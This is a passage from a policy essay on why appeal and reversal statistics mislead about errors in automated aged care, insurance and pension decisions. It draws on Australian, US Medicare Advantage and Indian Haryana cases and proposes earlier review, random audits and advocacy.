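Rae has used the low number of requests to defend the assessment tool. In June, in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), he again said that about half of one per cent of assessments go to review. Comparing reviews with all assessments is misleading because most of those 180,000 people may have had nothing to complain about. On the same basis, Medicare Advantage members' appeals in 2024 equalled only about 0.9% of all their requests, yet insurers reversed hundreds of thousands of refusals. When the interviewer, Sally Sara, asked whether there could be more mistakes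 that nobody knew about, Rae said the system could always be better.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 requests, patients appeal 20 of the refusals, and the insurer reverses 18. The reversal rate is 90%. Even if all 20 appeals were decided correctly, anywhere from none to all of the other 9,980 refusals could be wrong.

| Wrong refusals among the 9,980 not appealed | Wrong refusals in total | Error rate | Reversal rate |
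|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0.18% | 90% |
| 998 | 1,016 | 10.16% | 90% |
| 4,990 | 5,008 | 50.08% | 90% |
| 9,980 | 9,998 | 99.98% | 90% |

The same calculation for Medicare Advantage in 2024 gives an error rate between about 9% and 98%. Critics who quote the reversal rate as the error rate assume, without evidence, that decisions people didn't appeal were wrong as often as those they did. Officials who point to the small number of appeals assume, also without evidence, that almost all the other decisions were correct.

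Even the lower figure depends on what counts as a mistake. KFF notes that an insurer may reverse a refusal because the doctor's first request lacked a document. In that case, the insurer might have been right to refuse on the information it had, but the patient still waited for care she was entitled to.

A high reversal rate can also be a sign of a good appeals process. If a Medicare Advantage plan rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages plans to consider the first appeal more carefully. It may help explain why they reverse 67% of appealed refusals, compared with 47% for private Medicaid plans and 43% for marketplace plans, where there is no automatic independent review. A regulator who fined insurers for high reversal rates would give them a reason to reject valid appeals.

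A low reversal rate is also hard to interpret in Australia, because reviewers who confirm a level have checked the answers but not the formula.

### Who doesn't appeal

Older people have to know what to dispute before they can appeal, and Australians often can't tell how their answers led to their funding level. According to the Hindustan Times article, the review process can also be cumbersome and stressful. The Inspector-General of Aged Care cites a survey of retirement village residents, with 2,451 responses, that found widespread confusion about support levels, eligibility and how to apply. People chose whether to answer, so the survey can't measure how common the confusion is. But these residents have neighbours and village staff to ask, so someone living alone may well understand less.

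Cognitive impairment can both cause a mistake and prevent an appeal. A man with dementia who believes he still cooks every evening will probably think the result is fair. If he has no relatives, nobody else will object either.

This also makes appeal statistics a misleading guide to who has been harmed. Suppose the software makes 100 mistakes about people with involved families and 100 about people with dementia who live alone. If 30 people in the first group appeal and 2 in the second, mistakes will appear 15 times as common in the first group. An agency that used appeals to decide what to fix first would wrongly start with the people who have involved families.

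Illness has a similar effect. Someone just out of hospital may be too tired to gather medical records, and a wife who lifts her husband out of bed every day may have no time to write a letter. The Inspector-General of Aged Care argues that relying on complaints places an undue burden on vulnerable people, and that the process can re-traumatise some who have lived in institutions. She was writing about complaints to the aged care regulator, but a funding review also starts only if the older person asks for it.

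HelloCare (2026) reports that some Australian families are reluctant to seek a review in case it leads to a lower level. Rae said in his March interview that people who already have home care funding can't have their budget cut, however many times they are reassessed. If so, saying this in every decision letter would help. The promise may not protect a new applicant who asks for a review of her first level.

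Families may still doubt the promise, because a protected budget doesn't guarantee the same care. Rae's interviewer, Ali Moore, described Gaynor, whose husband has motor neurone disease. They used to get 14 hours of help a week and now get nine and a half, so on some days nobody can get him out of bed. Rae didn't know the details, and Moore suggested that prices might have risen while the budget stayed the same. If so, Gaynor may have no funding decision to appeal.

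### When the answer comes too late

An appeal takes time that some people don't have. The Nationals' *Aged care assessment failures escalate as review requests surge*, an opposition party's statement, says that the Australian department received 414 review requests between 1 November 2025 and 23 January 2026 and resolved two of them. The program was only 83 days old, so no request had yet reached the 90-day limit, and the department could have followed its own rules in every case while leaving 412 requests unresolved.

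Moore told Rae that people would be dead by the end of three months. Rae replied that assessments now take less than a month, so people can be reassessed fairly often. A new assessment would help someone whose condition has changed or whose first assessor made a mistake, but not someone whose accurate answers produced too low a level.

Head Topics reports that more than 6,400 older Australians died while waiting for Support at Home funding. They were in the ordinary queue, not awaiting an appeal, and the figure doesn't show that earlier help would have kept them alive. It does show that a wait of several months is longer than many applicants have left. If a woman dies before her review ends, a ruling in her favour can't give her the care, and her case may not count as a reversal. Many Australian requests were withdrawn, and no published count shows how many of those applicants had died, given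 up or obtained what they needed another way.

### Proving that you are alive

In 2022 officials in the Indian state of Haryana stopped the old-age pension of Dhuli Chand, who was 102, because government records listed him as dead. That September, he rode through the town of Rohtak in a mock wedding procession, with a band and a placard, to show officials that he was alive. Tapasya, Kumar Sambhav and Divij Joshi reported the case in a 2024 investigation for Al Jazeera, *In India, an algorithm declares them dead; they have to prove they're alive*.

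Haryana had begun using a database of linked family records to decide who was eligible for welfare. When a record in such a system is wrong, the state saves money until somebody corrects it, and the pensioner has to get it corrected with no pension to live on. A visit or phone call before the payment stopped would have cost the state very little and put the burden of proof on the office that wanted to make the change.

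Chand's case got attention because he had supporters and a talent for publicity. A bedridden widow with the same error in her record could not have organised a procession. According to the Al Jazeera investigation, the state's chief minister told the assembly that the database had stopped the old-age pensions of 63,353 people, and that 44,050 of them later turned out to be eligible. That is 70% of everyone affected, not just those who complained, so it is much closer to an error rate than the appeal figures from the United States or Australia.

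### Making appeals work better

Continuing a person's support until their appeal ends would protect people like Chand, as well as anyone whose home care an agency wants to cut. Suppose 1,000 people appeal against cuts worth A$10,000 a year each, and each appeal takes 90 days. Continuing their care would cost about A$2.5 million. If 600 win, the agency would have owed them about A$1.5 million of that anyway, so the protection costs about A$1 million. Some people might appeal just to delay a justified cut. But making everyone who loses repay about A$2,500 would frighten off many people with good cases, so an agency should recover the money only if the person was dishonest.

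Continuing existing support does not help a new applicant, who has none and needs a quick answer. Medicare Advantage plans must decide urgent requests within 72 hours if the normal wait could seriously endanger the patient's life, health or recovery. KFF found that the large plans' median time for such requests was about half a day. These are first decisions, not appeals, but they show that a large program can separate urgent cases from ordinary ones. Australia could do the same for reviews instead of relying on a single 90-day limit. Missing the deadline should also have a consequence, such as giving the applicant the disputed level of support until the reviewer decides.

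Independent advocates can explain a decision, collect evidence and write the appeal. According to Socialmag, the Ombudsman recommended explaining the routes to review more clearly. That would help people who can already act for themselves, but a man who doesn't realise his result is wrong needs someone to contact him. The assessment already records whether he has a cognitive impairment and lives alone, so the software could pass his name to an advocacy service, with his consent, whenever his result is low. The service's funding shouldn't depend on the department whose decisions it challenges. The appeal statistics don't show how much difference an advocate makes, which would be worth finding out before relying heavily on advocates.

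For the most serious adverse decisions, an agency could start the review itself. Medicare Advantage does part of this by sending rejected appeals to an independent reviewer, but the patient or her doctor still has to make the first appeal. A stronger rule would send every large cut, and every low result for a person with dementia who lives alone, to a reviewer before it took effect. If that covered 5% of Australia's roughly 500,000 assessments a year and each review took an hour, it would require about 16 full-time reviewers. They would need the power to change a result even when it followed correctly from the answers, because otherwise they would be repeating the delegate's job.

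Random checks of unappealed cases would allow an estimate of how many were wrongly decided, which is missing from all the appeal statistics. In the example with 9,980 unappealed refusals, suppose clinicians check 400 at random and find 40 wrong. The error rate among unappealed cases is then probably between 7% and 13%, or roughly 700 to 1,300 wrong refusals, compared with the 18 that appeals found. The clinicians should speak to the patients as well as read their files, because a wrong answer can look normal in a file.

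The agency should correct the 40 mistakes and then look for others like them. Officials told the Senate hearing that about 24% of Australian assessments took place by phone, according to The Medical Republic. If most of the mistakes came from phone assessments, for example, the department could offer home visits to everyone assessed that way, including people who had never thought of appealing.

### When an appeal is enough

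A right of appeal could be enough on its own if the person can easily tell that the decision is wrong, can manage while she waits, and can get back everything she lost. Suppose an insurer refuses to reimburse a woman for a taxi to a clinic she has already visited. She knows what she paid, she has had her treatment, and a later payment with interest corrects the mistake. If she has savings and can handle the paperwork easily, she loses little by having to appeal. Software could also approve requests in full without a human check, since the patient gets what she asked for, although the agency would still want to sample approvals for waste and fraud.

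Pension decisions are harder to classify. A computer can check age and income reliably, and the state can pay missed money later, but someone who lives on her pension needs that money for food in the meantime. A right of appeal could be enough for a small adjustment, or for a larger cut if the full pension continues until the appeal ends. An official should contact the person before stopping a pension.

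Appeal can't replace earlier review when software refuses, cuts or delays the daily help an older person needs to wash, eat or take medicine, or ends rehabilitation while they are still recovering. Even a successful appeal can't restore the weeks of care they missed. The case for reviewing first is strongest when the person also has dementia or has nobody to act for them, because they are then unlikely to appeal. A right to appeal should remain after that review, since the reviewer will miss some mistakes that a relative or doctor would notice.
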